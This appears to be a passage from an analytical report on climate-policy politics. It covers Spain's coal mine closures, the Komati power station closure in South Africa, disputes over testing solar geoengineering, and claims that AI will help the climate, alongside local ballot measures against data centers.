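People voted six months after the deal, before the deadline for closing the mines and with most of the money unspent. The result therefore shows how they felt about the promise of jobs, not whether the jobs arrived. Coal's share of Spain's electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. A town usually needs much longer than that to build up a new industry. A miner who retired early had an income in the meantime, but his children might still have had to leave to find work.

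### Komati closes first

Komati opened in 1961, and by October 2022 its last working generator produced only 121 megawatts. The Presidential Climate Commission, which advises South Africa's government, concluded that Eskom closed the station mainly because of its age and cost, not to meet climate goals. Eskom had known for years that the closure was coming, but much of the preparation took place shortly before the station closed or afterward.

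| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Eskom puts the first two of nine generators in reserve |
| May 2022 | Eskom begins formal talks with workers and unions about their options |
| October 2022 | The last generator shuts down |
| November 2022 | Many residents first see the study of the closure's effects, and the World Bank approves $497 million for the site |
| July 2023 | The World Bank financing takes effect |
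| Mid-2024 | Planned start of solar power at the site |

Of the $497 million, $416 million was for solar, wind, batteries and grid equipment, and $33.5 million was for dismantling the old station. Workers and the local economy were to get $47.5 million, less than a tenth of the total. Almost 90% of the money was ordinary loans, which Eskom has to repay.

Eskom says no permanent employee lost a job because of the closure. But by the time the station closed, it had only 236 permanent employees and 534 contract workers. About 1,300 people had worked there in 2017, so several hundred jobs had gone before the last generator stopped. Eskom's claim does not cover the people who had held those jobs, the contractors, or the shops that had served the workforce.

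A year after the closure, Eskom had trained 18 residents to install solar panels and enrolled 14 people in a small-business program. It forecast 1,500 to 2,000 jobs within three to four years, including some at suppliers and local businesses. The Parliament of South Africa (2025) reports that in March 2025 the municipality told visiting members of parliament that unemployment had risen and local business had declined. A community leader told The Outlier that many people had moved away and many of those who stayed were desperate, though some had found work at nearby coal mines. South Africa's president said the community was "left with no economic recovery plan," according to The Presidency.

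These accounts don't compare Komati with a similar town that kept its power station, so they can't show how much of the decline the closure caused. But they are consistent with one another, and some of the criticism comes from officials with little reason to exaggerate. PressPortal's *South Africa electricity committee scrutinizes Komati power station decommissioning progress* (2026) reports that when members of parliament returned in November 2026, they were concerned about slow progress, and that Eskom's managers conceded Komati had not been an ideal model.

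Eskom told the Presidential Climate Commission that pandemic restrictions limited its meetings with residents and that the unions had contributed to the delays. It also admitted that it could have built renewable energy at Komati while the old generators were still running. At least some people would then have had new work before the closure.

### The next closures move to 2030

Eskom had planned to retire three more old stations, Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina, between 2023 and 2027. In 2024 its board decided to run them until 2030, according to Engineering News (2024). Mining Weekly's *Eskom provides update on coal plants where decommissioning has been delayed* reported that the decision kept 17 generating units open, 14 of which had been due to close by the end of 2025.

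An Eskom representative told the commission in October 2023 that the company was slowing closures because of the experience at Komati and the energy crisis. The crisis was probably the bigger reason. South Africans were living with rolling power cuts (load shedding), and some critics said that closing Komati had made them worse. The closure can't have made them much worse, because the plant had only 121 megawatts left when it shut in 2022. Eskom has since reduced its average unplanned outages by 7,090 megawatts, almost 60 times that amount.

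Eskom's chief executive, Dan Marokane, estimated that the delay could cost up to 90 billion rand but would bring in about 102 billion rand in revenue, according to Mail & Guardian's *Eskom’s decision to keep coal plants running until 2030* (2024). The cost estimate covers the company but not the harm to people who breathe the smoke, and the stations are running under exemptions from air pollution standards. Marokane also acknowledged concerns that the delay would affect international funding earmarked for the shift away from coal, but said the partners had understood the reasons (Power Technology).

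By November 2026 South Africa had gone more than 550 days without load shedding and had about 4,274 megawatts to spare, according to SAnews' *Eskom recovery powers on* (2026). Business Day (2026) attributes the improvement to better management, but also to the unpopular decision to keep the three stations open.

Despite the surplus, there is still disagreement over when to close the coal stations. Energy News Network's *Eskom coal decommissioning decision on five stations due by end of September* (2026) reports that Eskom planned to close about 5,260 megawatts of coal power by 2029. At the current 68% average availability of Eskom's plants, that capacity would supply about 3,600 megawatts, so closing it all today would use up most of the surplus. Only about half of the renewable projects that have won grid access and sales contracts since the 2019 national electricity plan have been built.

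Marokane said in July that a closure date without replacement power under contract was a "timetable to a supply crunch" (Creamer, 2026, *Eskom flags further coal-closure delays ahead of official update*). He promised a proposal by September for the years after 2030. Eskom was also due to decide by the end of September whether to close, convert or keep running the three stations and two others, Arnot and Kriel. In early September, Komati was still the only coal station Eskom had closed.

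Gwede Mantashe, the minister for mineral resources, objects to rich countries setting the pace for poorer ones. He argued in July that development can't be sustainable while millions of people are unemployed, poor or without electricity, according to SAnews' *Just Energy Transition must balance economic priorities and decarbonisation* (2026). Workers at Komati had similarly told the commission that they accepted that climate change was a problem, but not that it was the country's most urgent one.

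### Why workers doubt promises of help

In *Uncertain Futures* (2023), the political scientists Alexander Gazmararian and Dustin Tingley argue that people in fossil fuel communities often have good reasons to doubt promises of aid and new jobs. A later government can cancel a program, and investors may never come. Workers also lose bargaining power once a mine closes, because their union can no longer threaten to strike. Like the voters who needed to be more than 56% sure of repayment, they may therefore turn down a fair offer.

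Gazmararian and Tingley suggest making promises harder to break, for example by putting them into law, and easier to check, by giving local people a role and delivering visible benefits early. Spain's agreement had some of these features. The unions had signed it, parliament had made it law, and the government could pay for early retirement itself. Payments also seem to have limited the backlash against Milan's car ban.

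A promise of a new factory is harder to believe because it depends on a company that may not have signed anything. At Komati, Eskom could move its own employees to other power stations and says it did so. The jobs it hoped to bring to the town depended on loans, permits and contractors. Ministers weakened the plan further when their public remarks led some residents to hope the coal station would reopen, since residents who believed that had little reason to retrain.

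Spain negotiated first, but its other advantages may also help explain why it did better than South Africa. About one in seven Spanish workers was unemployed in 2019, compared with about a third in South Africa in 2022, so a laid-off South African was much less likely to find other work. Spain had enough electricity without its own coal, and it had fewer than 1,700 people to compensate, which it could afford. South Africa gets most of its electricity from coal, its coal industry employs tens of thousands, and Eskom was short of power and money. The evidence also differs, since Spain's consists of votes cast before most of the promises fell due and South Africa's consists of complaints made after a closure.

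Bolet and colleagues expect agreements like Spain's to work best where the industry is already failing, unions and employers are organized, the government has close ties to the unions, and the state can afford the cost. South Africa has strong unions with long-standing ties to the African National Congress, the largest governing party. But its coal unions can reasonably hope to postpone closures, whereas Spain's were negotiating over mines about to lose their subsidies.

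In November 2026 South African unions asked parliament to stop Eskom from closing any other coal station until the new projects at Komati are fully running and bringing visible economic benefits (PressPortal). This condition would give workers at other stations evidence that replacement jobs exist before they give up their own. But it would also let delays at one small site keep much larger coal stations open, and anyone who wants to keep burning coal would have little reason to hurry the work at Komati.

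## The dispute over testing solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space. Nobody would have to close a coal mine or replace a boiler, so it comes closer to a pure technological fix than almost anything else in climate policy. No government has deployed it, and the dispute so far is mostly about whether scientists may test it outdoors. Opponents have stopped two well-known tests that posed almost no physical danger, largely because they feared what the tests would lead to.

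### How it would work and what it would cost

The best-studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, about 20 kilometers up, where it would form droplets of sulfuric acid that reflect sunlight. Rain soon washes such droplets out of the lower air, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, so they stay up for about a year while winds spread them around the globe. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Poulin (2026), in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, puts the cooling in the year after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991 at 0.2 to 0.6°C.

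A second method, marine cloud brightening, sprays fine particles of sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. The clouds then form more and smaller droplets, which makes the clouds whiter. This method cools a much smaller area than the first.

Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that stratospheric injection could start to lower global temperatures within months. Cutting emissions can't work that fast, because much of the carbon dioxide already in the air will stay there for centuries.

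Solar geoengineering also looks cheap. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) put the direct cost of a large program at tens of billions of dollars a year. A $30 billion program would cost less than $4 per person on Earth each year, whereas subsidizing deep cuts in American emissions alone might cost hundreds of billions a year. Poulin cites far lower estimates, from $500 million a decade to $2.5 billion a year, which probably assume less cooling or simpler aircraft. None of these figures includes the cost of any damage the program might do.

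### What it would leave unsolved

A haze that reflects sunlight would not stop carbon dioxide from building up in the atmosphere. Some of that carbon dioxide dissolves in seawater and makes the ocean more acidic, which harms corals and shellfish.

The cooling would also be uneven. In one set of simulations that Poulin describes, part of the North Atlantic warmed while the rest of the world cooled. Models also show that average rainfall would fall if carbon dioxide kept rising while particles held the temperature steady. Lazard reports that for some regions, models differ even on whether rainfall would rise or fall. Much like the unsure voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, a farmer in a monsoon country therefore can't find out in advance whether the program would help him.

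Sulfuric acid droplets could damage the ozone layer, because chlorine left over from old refrigerants and sprays destroys ozone faster on the droplets' surfaces. Some researchers hope that solid particles such as chalk would do less harm, but Horton and colleagues consider sulfur the only material with a clear path to use.

The danger people mention most is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the flights stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high. Suppose the program had been canceling 1°C of warming. At today's pace, that much warming takes more than four decades, but after a sudden stop most of it could arrive within about ten years, leaving crops, forests and cities far less time to adjust. A brief interruption would do less harm, since the droplets last about a year and any country with suitable aircraft could resume the flights. A severe shock would probably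 happen only if a war or a political decision grounded the planes for years.

### Who could afford to do it

Horton and colleagues think a billionaire or a threatened island state could not cool the planet alone, even at a cost of a few billion dollars a year. Lowering temperatures by 1°C by 2050 would require a fleet of up to several hundred aircraft to inject 1 to 10 million tons of sulfur a year into the stratosphere. No existing plane can carry such loads that high, and the companies able to build one depend on their governments for orders and permission. Horton and colleagues count ten countries with the necessary industry, including Brazil, India and Japan, but argue that only the United States and China are powerful enough to carry out such a program against strong opposition.

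Harvard researchers continued this work in 2026. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue players are unlikely to control the world's temperature. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, adds that a government might want a program partly to display its power, which would make a larger program more likely. SRM360, a website about the technology, notes that rich individuals could run small programs, but these would have little effect on the climate.

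The conclusion about the two superpowers depends on a demanding scenario that Horton and colleagues themselves don't consider sensible. More countries could run a slower program, or one over the poles using modified existing aircraft, although one expert told Harvard Magazine (2024) that only the largest economies could afford even a polar program. A group of middling countries could also act together if neither superpower cared enough to stop them. Still, only a small number of governments could set the world's temperature, which leaves out roughly 180 others.

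### A balloon in Sweden

Harvard scientists began planning the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2015, with money mostly from foundations and philanthropists. A balloon would carry instruments to about 20 kilometers and release up to 2 kilograms of chalk dust. The instruments would then pass back through the plume to measure how the particles spread, how much light they scattered and how they affected the surrounding air. Researchers need such measurements for computer models because laboratories can't fully reproduce the stratosphere.

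The team planned its first flight for June 2021 from a space center near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The flight would only have tested the equipment and released nothing. In February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, joined three environmental groups in asking Harvard's advisory committee to call it off. They complained that the team had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers. They also argued that stratospheric injection could have catastrophic consequences, including termination shock, and could weaken efforts to stop burning fossil fuels.

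The committee advised Harvard to consult the public before the flight, which never took place. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. The Verge's *A controversial experiment to artificially cool Earth was canceled* treats the cancellation as a lesson in what happens when scientists test a controversial technology without consulting communities. Earlier consultation might have saved the equipment test, but it would not have answered the Saami Council's objection to the technology itself.

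### A spray of salt in California

In April 2024 a team led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, a city on San Francisco Bay. The team wanted to know whether its sprayer produced particles of the right size and how they behaved in open air, and it released far too few to brighten a cloud.

The city council learned about the test from The New York Times. City officials halted it in May, and the city's consultants found no measurable health risk to people nearby. In June the council voted unanimously not to let it resume.

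The startup Make Sunsets has released more material than either university planned to, with little consultation. It launches balloons filled with sulfur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Its early launches in Mexico led the government there to announce that it would ban the practice.

| Release | Amount |
|---|---|
| SCoPEx, first flight in Sweden | Nothing |
| SCoPEx, later flights | Up to 2 kilograms of chalk |
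| Make Sunsets, all balloons up to early 2025 | About 100 kilograms of sulfur dioxide |
| Mount Pinatubo, 1991 | About 15 million tons of sulfur dioxide |
| Cooling the planet by 1°C | 2 to 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year |

Physical danger therefore can't explain why opponents stopped the two university tests. In Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist who studies geoengineering, says the "very well-founded anxiety" is about what such experiments "will lead to next and next and next." Opponents also complained that nobody had consulted them. Neighbors of wind farms often object to the process too, but unlike the tests, a wind farm has physical effects on people nearby, such as the shadows it casts.

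Refusing a harmless test is coherent if its main effect would be to bring a harmful program closer. But a test can also show that a method doesn't work. SCoPEx might have found that chalk was worse for ozone than chemists had hoped, which would have helped the opponents. It was odd for a city of fewer than 80,000 people to decide such a question, but no higher authority had rules for it, so the decision fell to whoever controlled the site.

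Outdoor tests have gone ahead in Australia. Researchers there have worked since 2016 on brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef to cool the water and protect the coral, and as of late 2025 they were still spraying salt water from a barge. The Australian government pays for most of the work, which has continued even though critics call it costly and a distraction. One likely reason is that much of the benefit would go to people who live near the reef, many of whom earn their living from it, whereas Alameda had nothing comparable to gain.

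### The case for a non-use agreement

In January 2022 a group of researchers published an open letter calling for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering, and hundreds of others have since signed it. Governments that joined would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments on their territory, grant patents for it, use it if others developed it, or support its adoption as a policy option in international bodies. The campaign opposes exploring "planetary techno-fixes as a climate policy option," according to its website, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement.

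One argument for the agreement is that the prospect of cheap cooling would reduce the pressure to cut emissions, an effect known as moral hazard. Olaf Corry, who studies the security implications of geoengineering at the University of Leeds, warned in The Ecologist's *Weaponising solar geoengineering* that people could use the technology to delay or avoid decarbonization. George David Banks, a former adviser to President Trump, has since said the White House should support the technology as "a good insurance policy for continued fossil fuel use" (Hiar, 2026, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*).

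The campaign's second argument is that somebody would have to choose a temperature for the whole world and keep to it for decades, and no existing institution could make that choice fairly or compensate the losers. India might want more cooling than Russia, and a country that suffered a drought would blame the program whether or not it was the cause. The poorest countries would have the least influence over the choice.

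The third argument is precaution. Nobody can test the full effects of solar geoengineering on monsoons, ozone and ecosystems without deploying it, and deployment would be hard to stop because of termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow.

Supporters of research reply that precaution also applies to warming. A government facing repeated lethal heat waves may decide to spray particles regardless of what the academics signed in 2022, and everyone would be better off if it understood the method first. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that a leading scientist told a meeting in September that the technology has no "showstopper" risks and deserves treatment as a serious option. That is a strong claim, since nobody has tried the method. In *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, Roberts (2026) interviewed Dakota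 Gruener, whose organization maps the gaps in scientists' knowledge of it, including a factor-of-two disagreement on basic aerosol physics.

Researchers respond to the question of authority by seeking to widen the group that does the research. The Degrees program funds 170 researchers on 37 projects in the Global South, so that the countries likely to be most affected have their own experts. In *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, Talati (2025) calls for inclusive and accountable oversight of research now.

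The argument about authority seems strong against using the technology and much weaker against studying it. If governments stopped funding research, private companies in countries that hadn't signed could continue, and they would have less reason to publish unfavorable results. But the campaigners are right that research gives people and firms a stake in the result.

### Does hearing about it weaken support for cutting emissions?

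Psychologists and economists have tested moral hazard by telling some people about geoengineering and then measuring their support for cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) gave more than 650 Germans the chance to spend their own money on carbon offsets. If anything, those who had learned about stratospheric injection bought more than the others, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

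Kahan and colleagues (2015) found that Americans and Britons who first read about geoengineering research were less divided along cultural lines over a study of climate change than those who first read about stricter limits on emissions. Solution aversion would predict this, since people who dislike regulation have less reason to object to geoengineering.

Raimi and colleagues (2019) did not find that reading about geoengineering made American conservatives less skeptical about climate change. When the text presented geoengineering as a major solution, readers worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less. These effects were weaker when the text presented it as a small part of the solution. Politicians who want to promote the technology are more likely to describe it as a major solution.

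Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) set up a game in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering, and the others, the citizens, chose how much to contribute to ordinary emissions cuts. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to contribute less, and avoided geoengineering even when it would have helped the group.

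The evidence gives little support to the fear that ordinary people will relax about climate change as soon as they hear of solar geoengineering. But these experiments lasted minutes and did not include ministers and oil executives, the people who matter most. Banks's remark is only one man's pitch, but it is more relevant to the worry about them than another survey of the public would be.

### State bans and chemtrails

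Since 2023, lawmakers in 38 American states have introduced 133 bills to ban solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, according to the University of Houston (2026). Three states have enacted bans: Tennessee in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* reports that only one of 70 bills became law in the latest session.

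Much of the demand for these laws comes from the chemtrail theory, the belief that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals secretly sprayed on the population. The trails are mostly ice that forms when water vapor in the exhaust freezes. Poulin cites a 2017 study in which at least 10% of Americans thought the theory was completely true. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has echoed the theory and supports the state bans.

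The laws are hard to sort into those based on the conspiracy theory and those based on real risks, because they combine both. Tennessee's law says that the risk to health and the environment from large-scale geoengineering is "currently not well understood," according to the Environmental Law Institute. Most scientists in the field would agree. But Xataka On's *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law* reports that the same law also says the federal government or others acting for it "may conduct geoengineering experiments by intentionally dispersing chemicals."

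Ileana Garcia, who sponsored Florida's bill, complained of "unauthorized activity" that neither the federal government nor the states regulated, a fair point given what Make Sunsets had done. Her bill included felony charges and fines of up to $100,000, according to The Daily Climate's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments*. The final law also requires regulators and airport officials to respond when residents report chemtrails, according to SRM360.

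Louisiana's legislature went further toward the chemtrail theory in 2026. *Senate Bill No. 189* (Fesi, 2026) extends the state's ban to substances released "by the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine." Believers in chemtrails think they see ordinary planes spraying such substances every day, although no serious proposal for solar geoengineering depends on ordinary planes over Louisiana.

These laws would do almost nothing to stop a national program, which could launch its flights from elsewhere. They can stop a university from running a small test, so they mostly prevent the research that might settle the stated doubts about safety. The University of Houston suggests requiring permits instead, which would prohibit unauthorized releases like those by Make Sunsets but still allow supervised research.

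### Money and political interest in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Stardust Solutions, a startup with Israeli and American roots, announced that it had raised $60 million to develop and test stratospheric injection. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, a report from Geoengineering Monitor, which opposes the technology, calls this the field's largest funding round and says total research funding almost tripled in 2025. Some of the increase is public money. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £57 million to geoengineering research, which includes a few small outdoor experiments.

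Stardust is developing its own particles. Three people affiliated with the company contributed to *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), a laboratory study of how stratospheric gases stick to mineral dust, which matters for ozone. Publishing such work answers some complaints about secrecy, but it is still unclear whether the company has tested anything outdoors. Its investors are betting that governments will eventually pay for the technology. If they are right, a few firms stand to gain a great deal from a decision that affects everyone, and by Olson's argument, those firms are likely to lobby for it effectively.

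Most environmental groups once treated solar geoengineering as taboo, but the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the largest in the United States, now has a research program, and others openly call for more study. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Attitudes have changed mainly because the climate has kept warming. The United Nations now accepts that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach.

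Politicians are interested but mostly won't say so publicly. Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, quotes two former officials who say that policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering the technology. Both now work in this field, so they may be inclined to see growing interest. One, Craig Segall, says the interest is still largely on the left. The other, Cynthia Scharf, worries that right-wing populists could seize on the technology in a crisis. That would be a sharp reversal, since Kennedy and Germany's AfD have so far attacked it, but Banks's pitch shows how it might happen.

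At the same event, Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian researcher, said that if President Trump wanted to reflect sunlight, "tomorrow or next week we could be heading to deployment." A full program couldn't start that soon without the necessary aircraft, but a government could start a small one with existing planes, and the decision itself might take only a week.

### Why there are no international rules

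Governments have agreed on very little. In 2010 the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention asked countries not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except for small scientific studies, until there was enough science to justify it. The request isn't binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

Switzerland has twice made more modest proposals to the UN Environment Assembly. In 2019 it proposed an assessment of geoengineering, which the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed. In February 2024 it proposed a group of experts to study the risks and possible uses of solar geoengineering. African countries, along with Mexico, Colombia and others, thought such a group might make the technology respectable and wanted the text to support non-use. The United States, among others, preferred to leave the science to other bodies. The assembly normally acts by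 consensus, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. At the next assembly, in December 2025, nobody proposed a resolution on the subject.

These countries couldn't even agree to study the question because they expected the study to influence the answer. Countries that might want the technology later also have little reason to restrict it, and those that fear it don't want to help write rules for its use.

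The consensus rule makes such disagreements much harder to resolve, as the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, showed on issues other than solar geoengineering. The conference closed on November 22, 2026, two days late, without adopting its main decision, the Antalya Pact. Its president, Murat Kurum, told delegates that the text had not passed because some parties objected, according to Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026). AFP's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) attributes the failure to divisions over fossil fuels and climate science.

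Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union. They wrote for Third World Network, a campaign group that usually sides with developing countries. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a "transition away from fossil fuels," and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its flaws. But the EU's demand could block the pact only because other countries refused to include those words.

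Suppose 30 of 200 parties reject any text that names fossil fuels, and the EU and its 27 members reject any text that doesn't. Then 170 parties would accept a text that names them, and 172 would accept one that doesn't. Either text would pass easily by majority vote, but both fail under consensus. A conference president can sometimes overrule a single objector, as the Mexican president of the 2010 conference did with Bolivia, but can hardly overrule a bloc that includes some of the world's largest economies.

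Countries have never agreed on a voting rule for these conferences, partly because oil exporters opposed one in the 1990s. The parties in Antalya also failed to reach consensus on the agenda item about decision-making, so it moves automatically to the next conference.

No treaty specifically forbids a country from starting a solar geoengineering program, so a failure to reach consensus favors governments that may want one over those that want a ban. African governments have begun to look for a way around this. In December 2025 they opened talks on a non-use agreement among willing countries, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)* (2025). Such an agreement needs nobody else's consent, but it would bind only the countries that sign it, and the United States and China, which matter most, could stay out.

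## Artificial intelligence as a promised climate solution, and votes against data centers

Several AI industry leaders expect artificial intelligence to help solve climate change, mainly by making clean technology better and cheaper. But AI runs in data centers, large buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and often water for cooling, and some people have to live near them. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided dozens of local measures on data centers and sided against the industry in all but one.

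### What the industry's leaders expect

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the broadest claim. In a September 2024 essay quoted by Fortune (2024), he listed "fixing the climate" among the "astounding triumphs" to come, along with a space colony and the discovery of all of physics, though he expected progress to be incremental.

According to TechSpot, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it," and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." But if poor organization is the reason for failure, AI can solve the problem only if its inventions need less organizing than the ones people already have.

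Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific and more careful in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, which would make limiting climate change so much cheaper and less disruptive that many objections would become "moot." He adds that technology isn't the only thing holding back progress on the climate. He also writes that individuals usually adopt a useful technology in the end, while the technologies that are "truly hampered, like nuclear power, tend to be collective political decisions." Many climate measures are also collective political decisions.

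### An estimate of the emissions AI could avoid

Researchers from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq estimated that by 2035 AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025, *Green and intelligent*). That is roughly 6 to 10% of current global emissions.

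They studied three sectors that produce about half of global emissions. For each clean technology, they rated how affordable, attractive and accessible it was in 2023, and how it would probably rate in 2035 with and without help from AI. They then converted the ratings into market shares using the S-shaped curve that earlier technologies had followed, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again. For electricity and cars, they also estimated how much more use people would get out of the same equipment. Better wind forecasts, for example, let a grid rely less on standby power plants.

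| Sector | What AI would do | Emissions avoided in 2035 (billion tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Get more usable power from wind and solar | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Increase sharing and make electric cars cheaper | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

Stern and colleagues also expect all data centers and AI, including uses unrelated to the climate, to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tons of emissions a year. Even with the lowest estimated saving and the highest estimated increase, the net saving would be 1.6 billion tons a year.

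More than half of the upper estimate comes from meat and dairy. The estimate assumes that substitutes take 27 to 50% of the market with AI, compared with 8 to 14% without it. Besides taste and price, substitutes face legal obstacles, since Italy, Florida and Alabama have passed bans on selling lab-grown meat. Leaving out meat and dairy reduces the saving to about 2.3 billion tons, which is still more than the data centers would add.

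The estimate also leaves out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper. If AI cut emissions per kilometer of car travel by 20%, but cheaper rides led people to travel 10% farther, emissions would fall by only 12%. The estimate also excludes AI that helps companies find oil or sell more flights. The total is best read as what AI could achieve if people adopted it and changed little else.

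The figure for data centers looks reasonable but uncertain. Stern and colleagues note that two 2025 forecasts from the International Energy Agency fall between their low and middle scenarios. *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (Dotson 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cites a high projection that American data centers will use 600 terawatt-hours by 2028, or nearly 13% of the country's electricity. Gas plants emit about 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, so if they supplied all of it, they would emit about 240 million tons a year. Elsayed-Ali (2025) reports that, by the companies' own records, Google's emissions had risen by 48% and Microsoft's by 29%, although both advertise their use of AI for sustainability.

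A net saving also wouldn't justify building every data center. Dotson points out that most of the new computing power will serve chatbots and similar products, while the specialized AI systems useful for climate work will need only a small fraction of it. A country could therefore get most of the climate benefit with far fewer data centers.

### Is technology what's missing?

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject the premise that climate action must wait for an invention. They write that renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuels and that "the real barriers are social, economic, and political." They also extend the alignment problem, which AI researchers define as the problem of making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values, to the economy. They argue that an economy built around endless growth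 isn't aligned with human wellbeing or the environment, so the AI it produces is unlikely to be. Dotson likewise blames fossil fuel companies and a lack of political will, and warns against waiting. In one stylized comparison, delaying deep cuts in American emissions and then making them quickly leads to more than four times the total emissions of starting now.

People who say the necessary technology already exists overstate how complete it is. Stern and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The agency's 2023 update lowered that share to about 35%, which is still a large part of the cuts.

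Dotson uses the Manhattan Project to show what commitment can do, but the example better suits the argument Alvin Weinberg used it for in 1966, that engineering is easier than politics. Once the president had decided, the project didn't need millions of people to replace their boilers or a mining town to give up its employer. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on energy and material use, including the electricity that data centers use. Such caps would stop rebound effects, but the people who lost out would have strong reason to fight them. The proposal is meant to get around a lack of political agreement, but it needs that agreement to work.

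Cheaper technology does weaken opposition in some cases. Solar power and lithium-ion batteries both cost about 90% less than in 2010, so many places can now cut emissions without raising anybody's bill. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example of 100 voters, a better design that cut the possible loss from 0.8 to below 0.5 would lead the unsure voters to expect a gain on average, and the reform would pass unanimously without compensation.

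A different technology can also face less local opposition. British planners, for example, approved solar projects far more often than wind projects. If AI made solar panels and batteries good enough to replace some wind turbines, fewer neighbors would object.

But a lower price doesn't prevent other losses. Halving the cost of a wind turbine doesn't help a neighbor whose house loses value, and cheaper solar power closes coal mines sooner. Somebody still has to host the equipment and pay for the grid, however good the design is. Even where cost is the main complaint, cutting it may not win many people over. In the German experiment with hypothetical heating laws, a much lower cost raised support less than half as much as an endorsement from the respondent's own party.

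In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a broader version of this argument. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on its capabilities. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Developing a new battery material is closer to a checkable task, since a laboratory can test the result, while working out a fair deal between a coal region and the rest of a country is closer to an open-ended one.

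### Forty-one local votes

The AI industry needs sites for data centers, and has met much the same opposition as wind farms. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures on the November 3 ballot in 10 states. CNBC described them all as restrictions, but *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) shows that about a third would have helped or endorsed data centers.

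| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all or some data centers | 17 | Passed |
| Pause construction for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Express opposition, with no legal force | 2 | Passed |
| Express support, with no legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Allow or advance development at a particular site | 6 | Failed |
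| Require more review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

These results somewhat overstate how widespread the opposition is. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 41 measures, of which 21 were in Ohio, including four on rezoning in the town of Wilmington. Measures like these also tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Still, the opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. After Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium in Maine, communities across the country turned to local ballot measures instead, according to the consultancy MultiState.

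The residents won, although Olson's argument implies that a few very rich companies should have beaten thousands of scattered people. The costs of a data center, like the benefits, are concentrated. They fall on the people around it, who need only a petition and a majority vote, and companies find it harder to lobby a whole town than a council.

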